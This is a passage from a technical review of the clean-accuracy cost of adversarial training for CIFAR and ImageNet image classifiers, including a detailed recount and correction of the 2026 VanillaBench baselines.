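The 250 additional epochs took as much computation as 750 ordinary ones. If the starting network was trained for 300 epochs, that training took less than half as much computation and brought more than twice the gain. Anyone can download the starting network for free, so authors who count only their own training runs understate the robust network's training budget. An equal-computation baseline would have to be the undefended starting network trained for hundreds more epochs.

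Training the standard and robust networks for the same number of epochs shows the effect of replacing ordinary images with perturbed ones while keeping the rest of the schedule the same. Giving them equal computation instead shows how much clean accuracy someone with a fixed amount of hardware gives up by choosing the robust network. The drop is usually larger with equal computation.

### More training images for the robust network

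The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a measured drop of 1.1 points in clean accuracy, but it trained on 300 million synthetic images. If those images would also help an undefended network, the true drop is larger. No undefended network on the leaderboard trained on them, so only rough limits on the bias are available.

The matched drop can't exceed 6.3 points, because the robust network's clean accuracy is 93.68%. The drop is 2.5 points against the undefended network with 96.15% that scored the synthetic images in the 2023 diffusion study. Synthetic images would also help an undefended network less than a robust one. A million of them raised the clean accuracy of a robust WideResNet-28-10 by 6.6 points, but the undefended RobustBench baseline misclassifies only 5.2% of images, so it can't gain that much. Synthetic images might not help ordinary training at all, since the diffusion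 model learned from the same 50,000 photographs.

On ImageNet, unequal training data can turn the drop into a gain. The robust ViT-g that Wang and colleagues trained on a billion web images has a billion weights and 83.9% clean accuracy. With standard training, the largest ViT in ARES-Bench, ViT-L, reaches 75.2% from scratch and 85.8% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The robust network is therefore 8.7 points ahead of the ViT-L trained from scratch and 1.9 points behind the pre-trained one. Even the second comparison favours the robust network, which is more than three times as large and trained on far more images, so the drop at equal size and data is probably larger than 1.9 points.

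### Choosing the final weights and the settings

Training produces a new version of the network after each epoch, and researchers have to pick one. If they pick the version that scores best on the test images, the reported accuracy is slightly too high, because that version's lead over the others is partly luck.

A rough calculation limits the size of the bias from selecting models on test data. If ten versions are equally good and their measured accuracies differ only by independent sampling error, the highest measured accuracy will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average. That is 0.55 points for 85% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 0.33 points for 66% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The real bias should be smaller because successive versions of a network get mostly the same images wrong. Selection on test data therefore matters for claimed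 gains of half a point, but it cannot explain drops that differ by five or ten points.

The stopping criterion matters more than the images used to apply it. Stopping adversarial training at peak robust accuracy, as Rice and colleagues did, lowers clean accuracy by up to one percentage point. Undefended training has no such trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, so this rule makes the measured drop slightly larger.

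Awad and colleagues used the opposite rule for their convolutional networks. They trained on adversarial images but used the loss on clean validation images to decide when to stop, which favours clean accuracy and makes the drop smaller. ImageNet researchers report their results on the validation images, so any choice made with those images, including the choice of recipe, biases the reported accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their recipes on 1,000 of these images. The sampling error at that size is far larger than a gain such as the 0.2 points of robust accuracy from weight averaging.

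Basic settings such as weight decay can have larger effects than any of this. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. Researchers disagree about the best value on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues chose ten times the usual value, Singh and colleagues found that changes around their default made no difference, and Liu and colleagues got their best results with no weight decay. In Liu and colleagues' runs on a Swin-S, raising it from 0 to 0.1 barely changed clean accuracy, which fell from 76.9% to 76.7%, but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.4% to 53.7%.

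Other settings change the accuracy of the undefended baseline. When Tang and colleagues trained an undefended MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, with AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent, its clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.6%. A robust MobileNetV3 would therefore appear to lose 4.4 points more when compared with the AdamW baseline. Switching to AdamW also made larger convolutional networks less robust.

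### RobustART: one recipe for every network

Tang and colleagues tried to remove such differences by training 49 architectures with the same settings, except for the optimizer. Every network trained for 100 epochs on batches of 512 images, with the same learning-rate curve, label smoothing and basic augmentation. The team used AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks without attention or convolution), because these fail to train with ordinary gradient descent. The benchmark would take about 20 years on a single graphics processor.

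The adversarially trained versions of six of the architectures differed from the undefended ones only in their training images, which came from a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell 18.5 points, from 76.3% to 57.8%, which is 2.8 points less than the drop Salman and colleagues measured at the same budget with a three-step attack. ViT-B/16 fell only 6.5 points, from 66.6% to 60.1%.

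This design works well for ResNet-50 because the undefended network's accuracy is normal for 100 epochs of plain training. The drop measures the effect of the perturbed images with the recipe and number of epochs held fixed. However, training the robust network took 21 times as much computation.

The shared recipe was meant to keep training differences from distorting the measured drop, but it leaves the undefended ViT undertrained. An undefended ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% when Tang and colleagues trained it with the augmentation that ViTs normally get. Against that baseline, the robust network's drop is 15.0 points instead of 6.5. They could not produce a robust counterpart with the better recipe because fully adversarial training failed to converge. Their conclusion that transformers lose less clean accuracy than convolutional networks therefore depends on the undertrained baseline.

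Tang and colleagues' results for batches that were half clean and half adversarial support this reading:

| Network and recipe | Budget | Undefended | Half adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, shared recipe | 16/255 | 66.7% | 70.0% | +3.3 |
| MLP-Mixer B/16, shared recipe | 16/255 | 62.6% | 68.3% | +5.7 |
| ViT-B/16, recipe designed for ViTs | 0.5/255 | 75.1% | 74.7% | −0.4 |

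Adversarial images raised clean accuracy when the training recipe had little augmentation. The gain disappeared with a suitable recipe, even at a budget 32 times smaller. Training both networks with the same settings is therefore a fair comparison only if those settings suit both about equally well.

### Thirty-six architectures with one training method

Awad and colleagues instead used the same adversarial training settings for 36 architectures, including DenseNets, ResNets, EfficientNets and ViTs, to test whether attacks built on robust networks also fool other networks. They trained each one with the "free" method, using four repeats per batch and a perturbation budget of 2/255. For the undefended versions, they used the published weights that come with TensorFlow.

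Eight of the larger pairs were tested on 2,000 clean images, two per class, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point.

| Network | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 68.1% | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 74.8% | 64.1% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% | 61.1% | 11.8 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 80.6% | 67.5% | 13.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.8% | 68.2% | 15.7 |
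| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.1% | 57.2% | 15.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.4% | 66.5% | 17.9 |
| NASNet-Large | 80.6% | 62.2% | 18.5 |

At 2/255, Salman and colleagues measured a drop of 6.7 points for ResNet-50 with matched settings, which is smaller than any drop in this table. Most of the difference probably comes from the training recipes. The robust convolutional networks were trained with no augmentation beyond standard image preparation, whereas the published networks used recipes tuned for clean accuracy. The recipe also affected clean accuracy among robust networks. Awad and colleagues' ResNet-50 has 60.6% clean accuracy, while the one Shafahi and colleagues trained with the same method, budget and number of repeats has 64.45%.

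Other mismatches affect single rows. The undefended ViT-B/16 is about as accurate as the pre-trained one in ARES-Bench (84.6%) and eight points more accurate than the one trained from scratch. It was therefore very likely pre-trained on a larger image set, which would account for much of its 15.7-point drop. The EfficientNet-B7 has the opposite problem. Its drop is the smallest in the table, but its undefended accuracy of 76.2% is far below the 84.5% that Xie and colleagues reported for ordinary training. A likely cause is image size, because Awad and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide and the larger EfficientNets are designed for bigger ones.

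The study is more useful for comparing robust networks with each other. All the ViTs trained for 300 epochs with the same optimizer and augmentation, so differences between them come mainly from the architecture. The robust ViT-B has 68.3% clean accuracy on the full validation set with 16-pixel patches and 59.3% with 32-pixel patches, though both versions have nearly the same number of weights. Comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks are less reliable, because the convolutional networks used a different optimizer and stopped training when the clean validation loss stopped improving.

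### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

Some conditions are easy to equalize. The two networks should have the same architecture, including the stem and any added blocks, and learn from the same images, including any used for pre-training or made by a generator. The evaluator should test both on the same images at the same size and choose their final weights using images outside the test set.

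The recipe is harder, because the best one for an undefended network is often not the best one for a robust network. One solution is to train both networks with both recipes. Debenedetti and colleagues published all four results for their small XCiT transformer in 2022:

| XCiT-S12 | Undefended, light recipe (78.96%) | Undefended, heavy recipe (80.53%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, light recipe (72.34%) | 6.6 | 8.2 |
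| Robust, heavy recipe (71.68%) | 7.3 | 8.9 |

The drop between the two best versions, 8.2 points, is the fairest single figure if the researchers spent about the same effort tuning each network, but they rarely do. A group that proposes a new defence may try dozens of settings for it and take its baseline from an earlier paper, which makes the measured drop too small.

Adversarial training uses more computation per epoch, so a careful study would report one drop at equal epochs and another at equal computation. Adversarially training a Swin-B like the one in ARES-Bench takes as much computation as 1,200 ordinary epochs. The equal-epoch baseline adds 300 and the equal-computation baseline another 1,200, so the two undefended networks together need more computation than the robust one. Repeating the runs to average out differences between random initializations multiplies the total. Bunzel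 calculated drops from published accuracies and proposes, as future work, testing existing robust and undefended networks under one protocol. That would remove differences in test images and software, but not in training recipe, data or computation.

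## 2026: a recount of 186 robust models against several baselines

In July 2026 Bunzel calculated the clean-accuracy drop for 186 RobustBench models, each against several baselines. The study, VanillaBench, covers 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 30 for ImageNet at 4/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 with a budget on the ℓ2 norm, and 38 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Bunzel took the robust models' accuracies from RobustBench and the undefended models' accuracies from published lists and papers, without running any networks. Readers can therefore redo the arithmetic, which changes some of the results.

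### The baselines and the mean drops

Three of the baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results: the best accuracy on each dataset, the median of the ten best, and the median of all entries. The fourth is the best accuracy published by the year the robust model appeared. For the fifth, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. The ImageNet figures come mostly from torchvision, using the older weights where it offers two sets. The CIFAR figures come from two public code repositories and the papers that introduced the architectures.

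Some architectures have no published undefended accuracy because their main users are robustness researchers. For these, Bunzel substituted a related architecture, a "proxy". Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only a proxy, and all 94 are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 models.

| Baseline | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Mean drop | ImageNet at 4/255 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published | 99.50% | 12.0 | 91.00% | 17.9 |
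| Best by the model's year | 99.50% | 11.9 | 91.00% | 17.8 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | 11.8 | 89.85% | 16.7 |
| Median of all entries | 98.90% | 11.4 | 82.60% | 9.5 |
| Same architecture, with proxies | 96.00% | 7.6 | 83.12% | 8.5 |
| Same architecture, exact matches only | 96.00% | 7.9 | 83.12% | 8.5 |

Each model has its own baseline in the year and architecture rows, and the table gives the median baseline. CIFAR-10 models trained under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lose an average of 7.7 points against the best network and 3.5 against the same architecture (4.0 for exact matches). The CIFAR-100 models lose an average of 29.5 points against the best network and 17.5 against the same architecture (14.0 for exact matches).

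The median of all Papers with Code entries is a poor guide to an ordinary network's accuracy. The site has only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset, most of them close to the record, so the CIFAR-10 median is almost three points above the 96.0% published for a WideResNet-28-10. The 105 ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, because some are for networks trained on only one or a few images per class. Whether the mean ImageNet drop is 9.5 points or 17 therefore depends partly on which results researchers submit.

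The drops also vary widely around the means. The largest same-architecture drop on ImageNet is 20.5 points, for the ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained with a single-step attack over 15 epochs.

### One network, three baselines

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy. That is a drop of about one point or almost six, depending on the baseline.

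| Undefended baseline | Clean accuracy | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 as published in 2016 | 96.0% | 2.32 | 1.6 |
| Best published network | 99.50% | 5.82 | 12.6 |

The first two baselines have the same architecture. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced it and reported a 4.00% test error for the 28-10 version, the median of five 200-epoch runs with flips and small shifts as the only augmentation. The undefended network on RobustBench has a 5.22% error, and its entry includes no paper or recipe. The 1.22-point gap between the two baselines is larger than the drop in clean accuracy measured from the weaker one, and about four times the sampling error.

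A company that could otherwise deploy the best available classifier loses 5.8 points of clean accuracy by choosing the robust network. That figure is a poor measure of adversarial training's effect, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training data. The smaller drops are better measures, but neither baseline is as large as the robust network or trained on its 300 million synthetic images.

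### Year by year

Bunzel also averaged the robust models' clean accuracy by publication year. The table adds the number of models in each average, counted from the leaderboards.

| Year | CIFAR-10 robust mean (models) | Best published | ImageNet robust mean (models) | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% (1) | 93.57% | – | 80.62% |
| 2019 | 86.99% (18) | 99.37% | 62.56% (1) | 87.54% |
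| 2020 | 84.56% (25) | 99.50% | 60.25% (4) | 90.20% |
| 2021 | 88.39% (23) | 99.50% | – | 90.20% |
| 2022 | 87.50% (17) | 99.50% | 72.64% (5) | 91.00% |
| 2023 | 93.16% (4) | 99.50% | 75.88% (13) | 91.00% |
| 2024 | 91.42% (10) | 99.50% | 77.35% (6) | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, mean clean accuracy rose by 4.3 points between 2018 and 2024, but the 2018 figure comes from a single network released by Mądry and colleagues. The dip in 2020 comes largely from a very small network with 44.73% clean accuracy. Without it, that year's mean would be 86.2%.

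The fall in mean clean accuracy from 2023 to 2024 also results from which models appeared. Three of the ten models from 2024 trained on only the 50,000 original images and reached 85% to 87%, while all four from 2023 used synthetic images. Two others from 2024 combine a robust network with an undefended one. The remaining five, single networks trained with synthetic images, average 93.16%, the same as the 2023 mean.

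Bunzel's figure for the best published accuracy in 2018, 93.57%, is too low. It corresponds to the 6.43% error that Zagoruyko and Komodakis list for the original 110-layer ResNet. They had already reported 96.0% in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2% in 2017. The mistake hardly affects the mean drop, because only one of the 98 models dates from 2018, but it distorts the trend. In Bunzel's figures, the gap to the best network grew from 6.4 points in 2018 to 8.1 in 2024. With 96.0% as the 2018 best, it shrank slightly, from 8.9 points to 8.1.

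On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy to the best network shrank from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. Most of the reduction came from a change of architecture. All five robust networks from 2019 and 2020 are ResNets or a WRN-50-2, while five of the six from 2024 are Swin or ConvNeXt networks or contain one. The sixth is a WRN-50-2 with 68.76% clean accuracy, compared with 68.46% for the WRN-50-2 that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020.

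### The best network used extra data

Bunzel calculated the Papers with Code statistics twice, once for all entries and once without those that used extra training data. The second version should be fairer to robust networks trained only on the standard images. But the best accuracy is the same in both versions on all three datasets, which suggests the filter failed.

It did fail for ImageNet. The 91.0% comes from *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network on JFT-3B, a Google collection of about three billion labelled images, and on a large set of web images with accompanying text, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The image-processing half of the network alone has a billion weights. Yu and colleagues removed 3.6 million images that were too similar to those in their test tasks, so the record is legitimate, but it used extra data. The CIFAR-10 record probably has the same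 problem. The previous record, 99.37% in 2019, came from BiT-L, which Google had also pre-trained on a much larger image collection.

Bunzel relied on the website's extra-data flag and warns that it may miss nuances. For example, it is unclear whether self-supervised pre-training on the same dataset counts as extra data, but pre-training on billions of other images clearly does.

The most accurate network in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* that was trained on ImageNet-1k alone is an EfficientNetV2-L with 85.8% accuracy. Measuring from that network gives a rough estimate of the true mean drop, 12.7 points instead of the published 17.9. About five points of the published figure therefore reflect extra data, a larger model or both.

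The extra-data label is also misleading for the robust models. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 (26 of 98) used extra data. RobustBench does not apply the label to the network trained with 300 million synthetic images, so that network counts among the other 72, but it does apply the label to a MeanSparse version of the same network.

### Mismatched architectures

The same-architecture baselines are the most useful part of VanillaBench, but their weakest point is the use of proxies for some architectures. Bunzel compared the WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust CIFAR-10 networks, with a WideResNet-40-8 proxy that reached 95.34%. The proxy has 36 million weights, compared with 267 million in the robust network, and is less accurate than the similarly sized WideResNet-28-10.

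Part of the difference comes from how Zagoruyko and Komodakis prepared the images. They published the 40-8 result only for an older method of normalizing pixels, which gave the 28-10 an error of 4.17% instead of 4.00%. They reached 96.2% accuracy with the 40-10, a wider version of the 40-8, so an undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than 95.34%.

Bunzel argues that proxies don't bias the CIFAR-10 results, because the mean drop is similar with them (7.6 points) and without them (7.9). But the two means cover different sets of robust networks, so their similarity doesn't prove this. A more direct check, replacing 95.34% with 96.0% for the 13 CIFAR-10 models built on a WideResNet-70-16, raises the mean drop by only 0.1 points, so Bunzel's conclusion holds for CIFAR-10.

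It does not hold for CIFAR-100. Zagoruyko and Komodakis published no CIFAR-100 accuracy for the WideResNet-40-8, and Bunzel's figures imply that the CIFAR-10 accuracy was used instead. The most robust CIFAR-100 model in VanillaBench has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated drop of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 has a published CIFAR-100 accuracy of 80.75%, which would make the drop 5.6 points. Using 80.75% as the baseline for all nine CIFAR-100 models in RobustBench built on a WideResNet-70-16 would lower the mean same-architecture drop from 17.5 points to 14.0, the same as for the exact matches alone.

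Exact matches have problems too. Bunzel lists the undefended CIFAR-10 accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 as 93.02%, after correcting an earlier value so low that one robust network had appeared to beat its baseline by 21 points. The corrected value still looks about two points too low, because Hou and Liu's undefended ResNet-18 reached 95.09%. Bunzel's own averages for the ℓ2 group can be reproduced exactly with a baseline of 95.11% for the pre-activation ResNet-18, a nearly identical network that normalizes before each convolution instead of after.

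Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, but ten of the models either combine two networks or have a modified architecture, such as a convolutional stem or an added MeanSparse operation.

### Two models that seem to beat their baselines

Bunzel reports only two cases where a robust model is more accurate on clean images than its same-architecture baseline, one by 0.39 points on ImageNet and one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget.

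The ImageNet model is almost certainly not robust at all. Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable ImageNet networks has 30 rows, and the last is an undefended ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The 29 robust networks average 73.01% clean accuracy, while all 30 average 73.12%, the figure in VanillaBench, so Bunzel counted the undefended network as robust. The VanillaBench baseline is torchvision's older ResNet-50 at 76.13%, which is 0.39 points below the undefended network. That difference is within the sampling error of RobustBench's 5,000-image test, so the two may well be the same network.

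One other pairing would also give a difference of 0.39 points, between Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a convolutional stem (76.30%) and torchvision's undefended ViT-B with 32-pixel patches (75.91%). That would be a poor match because Singh and colleagues used 16-pixel patches, and torchvision's ViT-B with patches of that size has 81.07%.

The CIFAR-10 model is a WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with extra real photographs. Its clean accuracy of 95.74% beats only its weak proxy, which has 95.34%. Two more networks of this type also beat the proxy, with 95.54% and 95.51%, so there are more than two cases. All three are 0.3 to 0.5 points below the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, which has 96.0%.

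### Models that distort the averages

RobustBench includes models trained for very different purposes. The 2020 network with 44.73% clean accuracy has five layers and was trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. Its makers proved for 32.24% of the test images that no allowed perturbation changes a correct answer. The network's clean accuracy is 54.8 points below that of the best CIFAR-10 network, and removing it from the list lowers the mean drop from 12.0 to 11.6 points. The network does not seem to affect the same-architecture mean, because the largest drop in that group is 15.8 points.

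Four of the "robust" CIFAR-10 models have at most 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy, has the smallest drop of all the exact matches, 2.2 points, because it isn't robust and the ResNet-18 baseline is low.

The two CIFAR-10 models with the smallest drops from the best published network, 4.27 and 4.31 points, get their high clean accuracy by mixing in an undefended ResNet-152. Bunzel attributes the 4.27-point drop to MixedNUTS, but it belongs to the adaptive smoothing model, which has 95.23% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the smallest gap between a robust model and any Papers with Code baseline is 1.02 points. Bunzel attributes it to a ConvNeXt-B with 75.90% clean accuracy, but only the MixedNUTS combination, at 81.48%, fits a 1.02-point gap.

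The five-layer network, the four broken defences and the two combinations have nearly offsetting effects on the mean drop from the best CIFAR-10 network, which is 11.9 points without them and 12.0 as published.

The combinations matter more in smaller groups. Bunzel's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean drop of 5.9 points from the best network, but the mean is 6.2 without the two combinations. Bunzel ranks models by standard AutoAttack accuracy, even where RobustBench lists a lower figure from a stronger attack. A MeanSparse network therefore ranks first with 75.28%, although an attack adapted to its extra operation reduced that to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

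### The same-architecture drops after correction

The table recalculates the mean same-architecture drops with the changes described above.

| Group | Bunzel's mean drop | Recalculated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.8 | Baselines of 96.0% for WideResNet-70-16 and 95.1% for ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | The same |
| CIFAR-100 at 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | Baseline of 80.75% for WideResNet-70-16 |
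| ImageNet at 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.8 | Undefended ResNet-50 removed |

Bunzel's main result still holds. Robust models on RobustBench average about eight points less clean accuracy than the published figures for their architectures on CIFAR-10, and about nine points less on ImageNet. After these corrections, no robust network has higher clean accuracy than its baseline. Using torchvision's newer weights for the six ResNet-type models that have them would widen the ImageNet gap to about 9.7 points.

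The drop is still largest on CIFAR-100 in percentage points, but Bunzel's conclusion that progress there has been much slower needs qualifying. The average robust model makes about 1.7 times as many errors as an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, and 3.1 times as many on CIFAR-10.

Contrary to Bunzel's claim, the same-architecture comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. The paired networks often differ in training recipe and pre-training, and many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra or synthetic images that their baselines were not. The drops from the best published network are calculated correctly, but they mostly reflect the gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and very large pre-trained ones.

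### Bunzel's caveats and proposal

Bunzel acknowledges that the architectures were matched by hand, often only approximately, and that some baselines come from original papers instead of a common test. Hugging Face has trimmed the Papers with Code lists, so the medians could shift if it added or removed a few entries. Bunzel also notes that AutoAttack doesn't measure robustness to other problems, such as corrupted images. The figure captions also contain errors. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables imply 95.23%, so the tables are the safer source.

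Bunzel proposes that every robustness paper report the gap between its model's clean accuracy and that of an undefended reference, next to its robust accuracy. Bunzel argues that a company told only that a robust classifier reaches 84% clean accuracy can't know whether it is giving up two points, which might be acceptable, or ten, which might rule the model out. Bunzel does not combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, because a single number would hide part of the trade-off.

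Bunzel thinks robustness researchers usually leave out the baseline because they compare their models with earlier robust ones and use architectures that rarely appear on the standard leaderboards. Bunzel suggests training undefended versions of the WideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-94-16, which would replace many of the proxies. For a group that trains a robust network with ten-step PGD, also training an undefended version for the same number of epochs adds about 9% to the computation.
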